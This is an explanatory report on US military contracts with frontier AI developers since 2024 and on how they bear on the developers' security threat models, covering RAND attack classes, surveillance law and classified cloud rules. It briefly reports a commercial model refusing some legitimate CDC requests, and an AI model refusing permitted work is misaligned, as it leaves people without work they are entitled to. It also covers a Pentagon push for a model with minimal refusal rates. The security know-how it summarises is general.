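# US defense contracts with frontier AI developers since 2024 and what they do to the developers' threat models

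## What is a threat model, and how could a government be an intruder at an AI company?

Since January 2024, the leading US developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have gone from restricting or avoiding military work to supplying the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025), some of them on classified networks. These companies also have to guard their models against theft, and the most capable thieves work for governments. The US government has the skill to break into an AI company and legal powers over American companies that no foreign state has, and it is now their customer. Deciding whether a developer still has reason to defend against that customer, or to say publicly that it is doing so, requires a few ideas from security planning.

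### Model weights and why anyone would steal them

A trained AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called model weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers using a huge body of data to improve the model's answers. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model on other machines, or alter it, without asking the developer.

The weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of nearly everything the developer paid for. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief would pay only that running cost. The thief would also need the model's architecture (its structure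 before training), but might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently, based on press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

A developer that serves a model over the internet can log what customers ask, refuse some requests and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this to someone who has their own copy of the weights. A government that already pays for access might still want the weights, because they would free it from the developer's terms.

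Developers have more than model weights to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND study to research know-how, which can leave a company through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Developers also store what their users type, and US surveillance law applies far more directly to those records than to weights.

### What a threat model contains

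A threat model is a statement of what an organization is protecting, from which attackers, with what abilities, and which attackers it has left out. Take an invented American developer, Fernhill AI. Its threat model might fit on four lines:

- Asset: the weights of its largest model, held in two rented data centers.
- Attackers: criminal groups, disloyal employees and foreign intelligence services.
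- Abilities: up to a hundred skilled people working for a year with $10 million.
- Left out: any state's top-priority operations, and demands backed by a court order.

No company can defend against everyone, so the exclusions matter as much as the rest of the threat model. Fernhill's engineers can use them to decide where to stop spending, and anyone who relies on Fernhill can use them to see what remains exposed. An American agency with the same hundred people and $10 million would face the same defenses, but because the list of attackers says "foreign", a reader cannot tell from these four lines whether Fernhill ever considered that agency.

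Real threat models are longer, and companies mostly keep them private. RAND accepts this because they contain details that a company cannot responsibly publish. But it also sees a problem with the secrecy, because if the theft of an AI model could harm the public, policymakers need some way to judge whether a company's defenses match the danger. To do that, policymakers and companies need a common vocabulary.

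### Five classes of attacker and five levels of defense

For a 2024 study, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, and sorted attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026.

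| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical case | Matching defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | $1 million | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
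| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Routine operations of leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts, years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

The people in an OC5 operation have skills years ahead of anything public. They use a state's legal cover, its ability to intercept communications, and infrastructure it has built over decades. The definition does not depend on nationality. The classes also rank operations, not organizations, so one agency can appear in two of them. A leading state can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year and reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

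The United States is one of the states most capable of cyber operations, so its top-priority operations fall in OC5 by definition, and many of its routine ones fall in OC4. RAND illustrates the scale of such operations with American figures, including 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011 and a Pentagon budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. An American developer that prepares for OC5 is preparing for a class of operations that includes its own government's, whether or not it intends to.

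The study's estimates of how hard such attacks are to stop apply less well to a developer's own government. RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine groups that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to break-ins and bribed staff. Its experts scored how feasible each would be for each class of attacker against an ordinary technology company. Eight were probably feasible only for attackers above OC3. But in most of its analysis of state attackers, RAND assumes a foreign nation working in secret. It warns that where intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil, companies will have a "significantly harder time" securing their weights than the study implies, but it does not say which countries it means.

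The defenses at the top of the scale are also partly hypothetical. SL5 calls for weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security and protection equal to that for Top Secret information. In 2024 RAND judged it "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. An American company would therefore have to ask for help from a government that is itself capable of OC5 attacks. The experts disagreed widely about these upper levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, so the benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 are rougher guides than those for the lower levels.

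### Three routes to a company's assets

A government can access what a company holds through covert intrusion, legal compulsion or agreement. The company does not know about a covert intrusion. It knows about a legal order and can contest it, but must obey if it loses. It can decline an agreement, at least formally.

Most of RAND's 38 vectors describe covert intrusion, and several of its real cases involve the US government. The Central Intelligence Agency and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which gave them access to dozens of countries' classified information over decades. The US government also has a standing process for deciding whether to disclose newly found software flaws or keep them for its own use. These examples establish that the government is able to intrude covertly, but they are much weaker evidence that it would intend to do so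 against an American company, since the victims of the Crypto AG operation were foreign.

A government can use the law to compel access instead of breaking in. The most familiar tool is the search warrant, which a judge issues if the government shows probable cause. The main statute for intelligence work is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Under Title I of the act, the government must show that court probable cause that an individual target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The court hears only the government's side when it reviews an application, and its orders are classified.

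Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, does not require individual court orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification describing their procedures, and the court can approve surveillance under it for up to a year. The government may then direct "electronic communication service providers" to help it target people who are not Americans and whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. It had an estimated 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A provider can challenge a directive before the court, which can hold the provider in contempt if it loses and still refuses to comply.

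Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance continued because directives already in force stay binding until they expire. The court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives March 17, 2027 as the existing orders' expiration date. Some lawmakers worried that providers would use the lapse to go to court and stop cooperating in the meantime. According to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), people on all sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail. A precedent supports that view, since the court ruled in 2008 that it could still enforce a directive the government had issued under an earlier surveillance law before that law expired.

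*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported on November 18 that supporters in Congress hope to restore the power through the annual defense authorization bill. It was not yet settled whether the bill would include it. Without new legislation, the government will generally have to return to individual orders under Title I, although two senior senators urged the administration in June to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

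Section 702 could let the government obtain a foreign user's stored conversations from an AI developer if the developer counts as a communication service provider, a term that Congress is considering whether to widen or narrow. Nothing in the Congressional Research Service's description suggests that Section 702 covers the developer's own weights. It could still affect their security indirectly, because a company that has to answer legal demands usually gives a few people the means to retrieve protected data quickly. RAND is particularly concerned about such emergency and compliance access because it bypasses many of the other defenses. Any intruder who finds this access can use it, so it is a weakness even if no government misuses it.

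Other statutes apply more directly to the product. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the developer Anthropic. The act lets the government direct private industry toward national defense.

RAND lists access by agreement among its attack vectors, although it is the hardest of the three to picture as an intrusion because the company allows it. In what RAND calls "organizationally approved access", some or all of a company's executives knowingly cooperate, perhaps for payment and often covertly. RAND's one example is Carnivore, a wiretap tool that the Federal Bureau of Investigation used to monitor internet traffic in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The example fits awkwardly because the bureau used Carnivore with court authorization, which places it somewhere between agreement and compulsion.

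The 2026 sequel has no such entry among its 44 vectors, perhaps because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalog only unauthorized acquisition. Access that executives have approved is, on most readings, authorized. The omission matters for military suppliers because a contract that lets a government run a model on its own machines could give the government more access than many break-ins would, and a list of unauthorized acts would not include that arrangement.

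RAND's "organizational leverage" also falls between agreement and compulsion. An outsider gains financial or legal influence over a company, for instance through an investment that looks harmless at first, and later uses it to force the company to give access. RAND's example is the Chinese company Huawei, which the US Department of Justice accused of using ordinary dealings with American companies to steal trade secrets. A government that is both a large customer and a regulator could exert the same kind of pressure, though RAND does not make that comparison.

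The most extreme case is "military takeover". On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. This was compulsion without legal authority, and it is the clearest case in RAND's catalog of a country's own armed forces seizing computer systems on home soil. RAND thinks such a seizure would not be difficult for a state but would have enormous downsides and probably provoke retaliation. One coup is very little evidence of what the US government is likely to do, but its inclusion in the catalog shows that RAND did not limit its idea of an attacker to foreign hackers.

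### Hardening and naming

A developer that considers its own government a possible intruder can respond by hardening or by naming. Hardening means adding defenses that make an intrusion less likely to succeed, whether or not anyone learns whom they are meant to stop. Naming means stating publicly that a particular government is a potential intruder.

A developer can harden its security against a government without naming that government as a threat, and vice versa. Fernhill could announce that it is working toward SL5 and build the isolated network without ever mentioning the United States. Its defenses would obstruct an American team as much as a Chinese or Russian one. It could also publish a frank paragraph about American intelligence agencies and leave its security unchanged. Hardening takes money and slows research, because fewer people can work with the weights and every transfer takes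 longer. Naming the United States takes almost no money or effort, but it may offend a customer.

This kind of hardening works mainly against covert intrusion. It does little against a valid court order or a signed contract, and the defenses that might help against those are different.

Anyone can read a company's published policies and check whether they mention the US government, but security hardening mostly happens out of sight because a detailed account of it would help attackers. Published policies that don't mention the government are therefore poor evidence that the company's engineers have ignored it as a possible intruder.

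## What have the AI developers sold to the US military since 2024, and on what terms?

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's published policy banned military use of its models. By July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had each won a Pentagon award worth up to $200 million, though the government committed only about 1% of those maximum amounts at signing. In 2026 the Pentagon began running several developers' models on classified networks. OpenAI had said in 2025 that its own usage policy would limit what the military did with its models, but in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use any model it bought for all lawful purposes.

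### OpenAI's ban on military use, and its removal

OpenAI's old policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" separately as examples. The new policy barred users from harming themselves or others. It kept developing or using weapons as an example of harm but no longer included the words "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported the change within days. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), an entry in an independent log of changes to companies' terms, gives the same date. Its summary covers new rules on profanity, romantic chatbots and children under 13 but omits the removal of the military ban, which was evidently easy to miss.

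OpenAI gave two explanations for the change. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, first said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because ordinary users could now build chatbots with its tools. Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and that the new policy was meant to allow discussions about such work. The later explanation fits the edit better, since OpenAI could have made the page more readable without deleting those three words.

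Felix said OpenAI still barred everyone, including the military, from using its technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, pointed out that a ban on weapons alone leaves room to support military operations in other ways. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the new policy emphasized legality more and safety less, and noted that much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Khlaaf seems to have anticipated OpenAI's contract for classified work two years later, which made lawfulness the main test.

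It is unclear how much OpenAI's old ban on military use had achieved. In 2023, OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and some US military personnel already appeared to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. Microsoft, a major defense contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was reselling OpenAI's software.

### First sales through Palantir and Anduril

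Anthropic and OpenAI each announced work with defense companies before either won a large award from the Pentagon. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data analysis company with many military customers, announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Anthropic's Claude models through Palantir. Claude would run as one component of Palantir's software, hosted on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Palantir's environment was accredited at Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems that may hold data classified up to Secret.

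The companies said Claude would help officials process large amounts of data, spot patterns, review documents and make decisions under time pressure. They did not publish a price or any limits on use. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* that Claude later provided the language-model support for Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military's targeting software, during the war on Iran that began in February 2026.

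Anthropic had probably worked for the government before the Palantir deal. Poulson reports that the company had collaborated with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) since at least late 2023, and Anthropic said in July 2025 that its first federal deployments began more than a year earlier. But the CIA is not part of the Pentagon, and the Palantir partnership is the first sale to defense agencies that Anthropic announced.

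OpenAI was moving in the same direction. Fortune (2024) reported in October that the company had hired Palantir's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. Fortune acknowledged that this might be an ordinary hire, but mentioned it alongside the January policy change and other signs of interest in defense work.

On December 4, 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a defense technology company. Anduril and OpenAI's *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024) describes a project to defend American and allied forces against drones and other aircraft. The companies planned to train models on Anduril's records of drone threats and operations, so that the models could combine urgent information quickly and reduce operators' workload. They justified the work partly by citing the AI race between the United States and China.

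The financial terms of OpenAI's deal with Anduril were private, according to Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024). OpenAI's models would become part of Lattice, Anduril's software for connecting sensors and weapons, which the Pentagon had been testing in the Pacific and the Middle East. The article suggests the deal might be connected to a new $100 million Pentagon contract that Anduril had won for handling battlefield data.

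OpenAI still prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. An Anduril spokesperson said the models would help operators assess threats faster and more accurately, which that rule would permit. But the announcement also referred to responding to "potentially lethal aerial threats", and responding to an attacking drone can mean shooting it down. Suchman had expected the new wording to allow this kind of support for military operations.

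### The $200 million awards of 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made its first direct award to OpenAI on June 16, 2025, and added awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. Each of the four awards has a ceiling of $200 million, for a possible total of $800 million (CDAO, 2025).

All four were other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon often uses for prototypes and which are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the July awards as fixed-amount prototype agreements, each with $1,999,998 obligated, or legally committed, at signing. OpenAI's award had the same form and obligation, so the government initially committed just under $8 million across the four companies. The July notice doesn't name xAI and lists the third recipient as "AIQ Phase LLC" of San Francisco, but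 CDAO's own release names xAI.

The four agreements would total $800 million only if CDAO exercised every option, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. CDAO had not done so for OpenAI by spring 2026. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of government contracts last updated on March 31, 2026, still listed an obligation of $2.0 million. The Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and the award's listed potential value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999.

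That last figure is hard to reconcile with a $200 million ceiling, and public records of these agreements are not very reliable. Poulson explains that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site, and that the government was phasing out anonymous access to the main database that did list them. There could therefore be later payments that are hard to find. Even so, the $200 million figure used to describe these contracts is the most the Pentagon might pay.

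The Pentagon ordered nearly identical work from all four companies, asking each to prototype frontier AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains" ("enterprise" means office and business functions). CDAO's release mentions "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself instead of only answering questions. In Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), a CDAO official said OpenAI's project would include software agents, somewhat like virtual assistants, to take over mundane tasks from people. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* lists health care access for service members and cyber defense among OpenAI's planned uses. Google offered computing infrastructure, including systems cut off from outside networks and authorized for Secret and Top Secret work.

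More detail emerged in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of heavily redacted documents, including later amendments. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and warfighting. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told Biddle that this was apparently the first explicit account of how closely the developers' engineers work with the Pentagon.

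All four agreements also contain an "information sharing" provision under which data moves in both directions. Anthropic described a similar exchange when it announced its award. It expected to fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data (train an existing model further on that data), to exchange technical insights, performance data and operational feedback, and to work with defense experts on how adversaries might misuse AI. For a developer's security planners, this means the Pentagon can learn a good deal about how a model behaves without breaking into the developer's systems. Anthropic's list does not include model weights or security plans, and redactions in the agreements make it hard to tell how far the provision extends.

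In 2025 OpenAI still presented its own usage policies as the limit on military use. A company official told Breaking Defense that every use under the June award had to comply with them, including the ban on developing or using weapons. The Pentagon's description of the same award includes warfighting. The two accounts can both be accurate if OpenAI's models help with planning or intelligence but are not used in weapons, though that boundary depends on how OpenAI and the Pentagon define "weapon".

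In October 2025, US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch, also gave OpenAI a one-year agreement for "AI platform training", which attracted almost no attention. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* records the agreement as worth $3.5 million, all of it obligated. That was about 75% more than the Pentagon had obligated under the much better known June award.

### GenAI.mil

The 2025 awards paid for prototypes. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform to give its general workforce of more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. Google's Gemini was the first model available. Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow.

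*The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million by mid-June 2026. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports almost 1.7 million by July 2, a little over half of the people eligible. Constantin's article describes the 1.5 million as daily users, but the Pentagon's May figure of 1.3 million counted everyone who had used the platform in its first five months. If the later totals are also cumulative, many of those people may have tried it only once or twice.

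Google's Gemini was the only frontier model on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. OpenAI expected to join in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*), but the Pentagon didn't add ChatGPT until August 31, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. The Pentagon added Grok the same day. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three models had cleared Impact Level 5 (IL5), the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. The Pentagon dropped its plan to add Claude after its dispute with Anthropic.

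Most of this work is ordinary administration. The Pentagon expects its version of ChatGPT to support planning, policy, logistics and paperwork, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work mentioned travel forms. GenAI.mil also seems to lag behind commercial products. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, and complained that they couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil. But the Pentagon said in a May press release, quoted in PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*, that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. The official may have had more capable agents in mind.

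### Classified networks and "all lawful purposes"

Microsoft won approval to offer some OpenAI models for classified work well before OpenAI agreed to supply them directly. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) notes that the approval covered use through Microsoft's Azure cloud at the highest classification level. OpenAI says it held back from signing its own classified contract because it did not think its safeguards were ready. The Pentagon came to depend on Claude in its classified systems. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, later called relying on a single model a mistake.

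In early 2026 the Pentagon sought to extend the 2025 agreements to its classified networks. It wanted an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose without limits set by the supplier. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

OpenAI reached its own agreement on February 27, 2026, at the end of the week in which that dispute became public. The next day it published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI also announced three "red lines", uses it would not allow. The published contract wording is narrower than the red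 lines in several places.

| OpenAI's red line | Published contract wording |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with listed laws. Since March 2, also no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
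| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions for which the same rules require human approval |

The limits on weapons and automated decisions largely restate rules that already bind the Pentagon, some of which are its own policies that it can rewrite. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published passage gives a version date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It cites the surveillance laws by their original names and years, and the published text has no clause that fixes them in their current form. Most of the contract remains unpublished, so such a clause could exist elsewhere in it.

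OpenAI trusts technical controls more than the contract's wording. It supplies its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on such a device. It also runs its own "safety stack", layered safeguards that include programs called classifiers, which flag prohibited requests. OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had told employees before the deal that the government was willing to let OpenAI build these safeguards itself.

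OpenAI says the safeguards let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the red lines. Its threat model therefore openly includes the possibility that its own government, a legitimate customer, might misuse the product. Theft is a separate threat, because the classifiers would not stop someone who had stolen the weights.

Critics concentrated on surveillance, where a lot of troubling activity may be legal. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that agencies may lawfully buy large amounts of information about Americans from data brokers, and that using AI to analyze it could amount to mass surveillance. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied to such concerns that the Pentagon had no domestic surveillance authority. But Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that the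 Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not think it needed a warrant.

The wording OpenAI added on March 2 improves on the February text by addressing this objection and naming "commercially acquired" personal information. But the new wording prohibits only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it may not cover information about Americans that turns up in work aimed at foreigners.

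### Does OpenAI's agreement keep out the NSA?

OpenAI's published contract wording does not exclude the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and is among the American organizations best able to break into a computer network. Such an exclusion would have been a notable limit on a government customer.

OpenAI's March 2 update includes a weaker assurance, which is that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services, and that serving them would require a new agreement. The new contract language that OpenAI quotes consists of two clauses about surveillance of Americans and mentions no agency. The affirmation might be in an unpublished part of the contract, or it might be a promise outside it. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's statements that week raised more questions than they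 answered.

Even if the assurance is binding, it covers only intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, which leaves out the CIA. OpenAI and the agency concerned can also end it by signing a new agreement. The February contract text sets conditions for "intelligence activities", so the two sides evidently expected other parts of the military to do some intelligence work.

Poulson adds that OpenAI's Cyber Command agreement was active on the day the company published the assurance. The agreement does not contradict the assurance, because Cyber Command is a military command and not an intelligence agency. But Cyber Command is close to the intelligence agencies. Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, used to run it and the NSA at the same time. The March statement therefore did not mean that OpenAI kept its distance from the government's hackers.

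The assurance also covers only what the NSA may do as a customer, not any attempt by the agency to get into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI did not present it as a security measure.

### The disputed clause on refusals

Documents from The Intercept's lawsuit have raised doubts about another of OpenAI's terms. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes P00003, an amendment to the 2025 agreement, which calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Developers train models to refuse some requests, so a clause like this would weaken one of the safeguards OpenAI had promised to keep. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day, three weeks before the classified agreement.

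OpenAI denies that it agreed to the clause. Its spokesperson said that the Pentagon had proposed the language in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the final contract did not include it. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Within hours, after Biddle contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents is labeled a draft.

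On this evidence, nobody outside the two organizations can be sure what OpenAI signed. But Biddle's documents, together with OpenAI's explanation that the Pentagon proposed the clause, show that the Pentagon wanted a model that would seldom refuse its requests.

### What Google, xAI and others agreed to

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies and left out Anthropic. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work that had used Claude had moved to other suppliers, that everything on Palantir's systems had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael also said that users of Maven, the military's targeting software, liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Michael had an interest in making the change look successful, but the remarks confirm that OpenAI's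 and xAI's models had reached Maven.

Among the four developers with 2025 awards, OpenAI's acceptance of the "all lawful purposes" wording is the best documented, because OpenAI published the clause. Judging by how the Pentagon behaved, Google and xAI probably accepted something similar. It demanded the freedom to use every generative AI product it bought for all lawful purposes, and it excluded the one developer that openly refused. In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the other companies' contracts for classified networks, so it is unclear whether Google or xAI negotiated limits like OpenAI's, stronger ones or none.

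In the table, "first military sale" means the first sale that the developer or the Pentagon announced. It excludes Google's earlier work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program that Google left after employees protested. OpenAI also did some work with the Air Force Research Laboratory before its June 2025 award.

| Developer | First military sale | Route | Ceiling | Usage limits | Latest status |
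|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anduril partnership, December 2024 | Through Anduril and Microsoft; direct since June 2025 | $200 million (2025 award); $3.5 million (Cyber Command) | All lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions | On GenAI.mil since August 31, 2026; in use on Maven |
| Anthropic | Palantir and AWS partnership, November 2024 | Through Palantir; direct since July 2025 | $200 million | Insisted on no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons | Excluded and in litigation; about 90% of classified work moved to other suppliers by September 2026 |
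| Google | Frontier AI award, July 2025 | Direct, through Google Public Sector | $200 million | Terms for classified use not public | On GenAI.mil since December 2025 |
| xAI | Frontier AI award, July 2025 | Direct | $200 million | Terms for classified use not public | On GenAI.mil since August 31, 2026; in use on Maven |

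## Who can reach the weights once the military is a customer?

A military sale can put a developer's model on computers run by a contractor or a government. The operator of those computers, rather than the developer, then decides who can access the weights, how their activity is recorded and when to revoke their access. The developer depends on its contract, its customer's security and any protection it built into the files before handing them over.

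Commercial developers already give up some control over access to their weights because they rent much of their computing. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a forum post about Anthropic's safety framework, notes that the framework excludes attacks by "sophisticated insiders" but argues that this term cannot reasonably cover employees and executives of Microsoft, Google or Amazon. On that reading, Anthropic had committed to defending its weights against the companies that host them.

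How much more control a developer gives up in a military sale depends on where the model runs.

| | Developer's own service | Accredited cloud | Government machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Commercial Claude | Claude in Palantir's environment on AWS | OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos |
| Who holds the weights | The developer, often on rented hardware | The contractor and its cloud host | The laboratory |
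| Who holds the keys | The developer | The Pentagon for its own data; unclear for the weights | Unclear |
| Who sees prompts and logs | The developer | The Pentagon and its contractors | Probably the laboratory |
| Who could copy or alter the model | The developer, and perhaps its host | In principle, whoever administers the environment | In principle, whoever administers the machine |

### A service the developer runs itself

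When a developer runs the model itself, the weights stay where they were. The developer holds the encryption keys and can replace the model at any time. The government customer only sends prompts and receives answers, so it learns how the model behaves but would have to break in, obtain a legal order or reach a further agreement to get the weights.

The developer also keeps control over what the customer can do. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect requests Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes block them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem together with the government and outside partners. Pentagon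 officials later cited the episode against the company, which suggests why a military customer might prefer a copy that the developer can't access.

### What the impact levels protect

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the Pentagon's rules for commercial clouds. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four impact levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. Work classified above Secret follows separate rules.

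| Level | Data | Who may share the hardware | Provider staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and low-sensitivity unclassified data | Any customer | Any nationality |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Other customers, with strong virtual separation | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons", such as permanent residents |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | Federal customers only | Same as IL4 |
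| IL6 | Data classified up to Secret | Federal customers only, on a closed, dedicated system | US citizens with a clearance |

IL6 accreditation begins with an outside assessor checking the service against the controls in the FedRAMP program's High baseline and additional requirements for classified systems. DISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency review the assessor's report, and DISA can then grant a provisional authorization. After that, each military customer decides whether to accept the remaining risk to its own data.

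The building must be approved for classified work. Users connect over private lines from SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret-level network, or over other approved circuits. The provider's administrators need at least the background investigation for a Secret clearance, and five or more of its staff must have passed the more thorough one required for the most sensitive posts.

These rules protect the Pentagon's data, and DISA expects some of the threats to come from the cloud provider. Military customers are supposed to have exclusive control of the keys that encrypt their stored data, which DISA says makes the data harder for hackers and the provider's own employees to read. The military can also make its data unreadable by deleting a key, which doesn't require the provider's cooperation. This lets it clean up misplaced classified files without telling the provider that they were there.

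In a public document, the Pentagon describes its suppliers' staff as possible intruders, but it still buys from those suppliers. The encryption rules cover the Pentagon's data but don't protect an AI developer's weights from the Pentagon. A developer that wants that protection has to arrange it separately.

An IL6 environment is closed to the internet, and only vetted Americans administer it. Chinese or Russian spies may well find it harder to enter than a developer's ordinary servers, though it makes the model much easier for the US government to reach.

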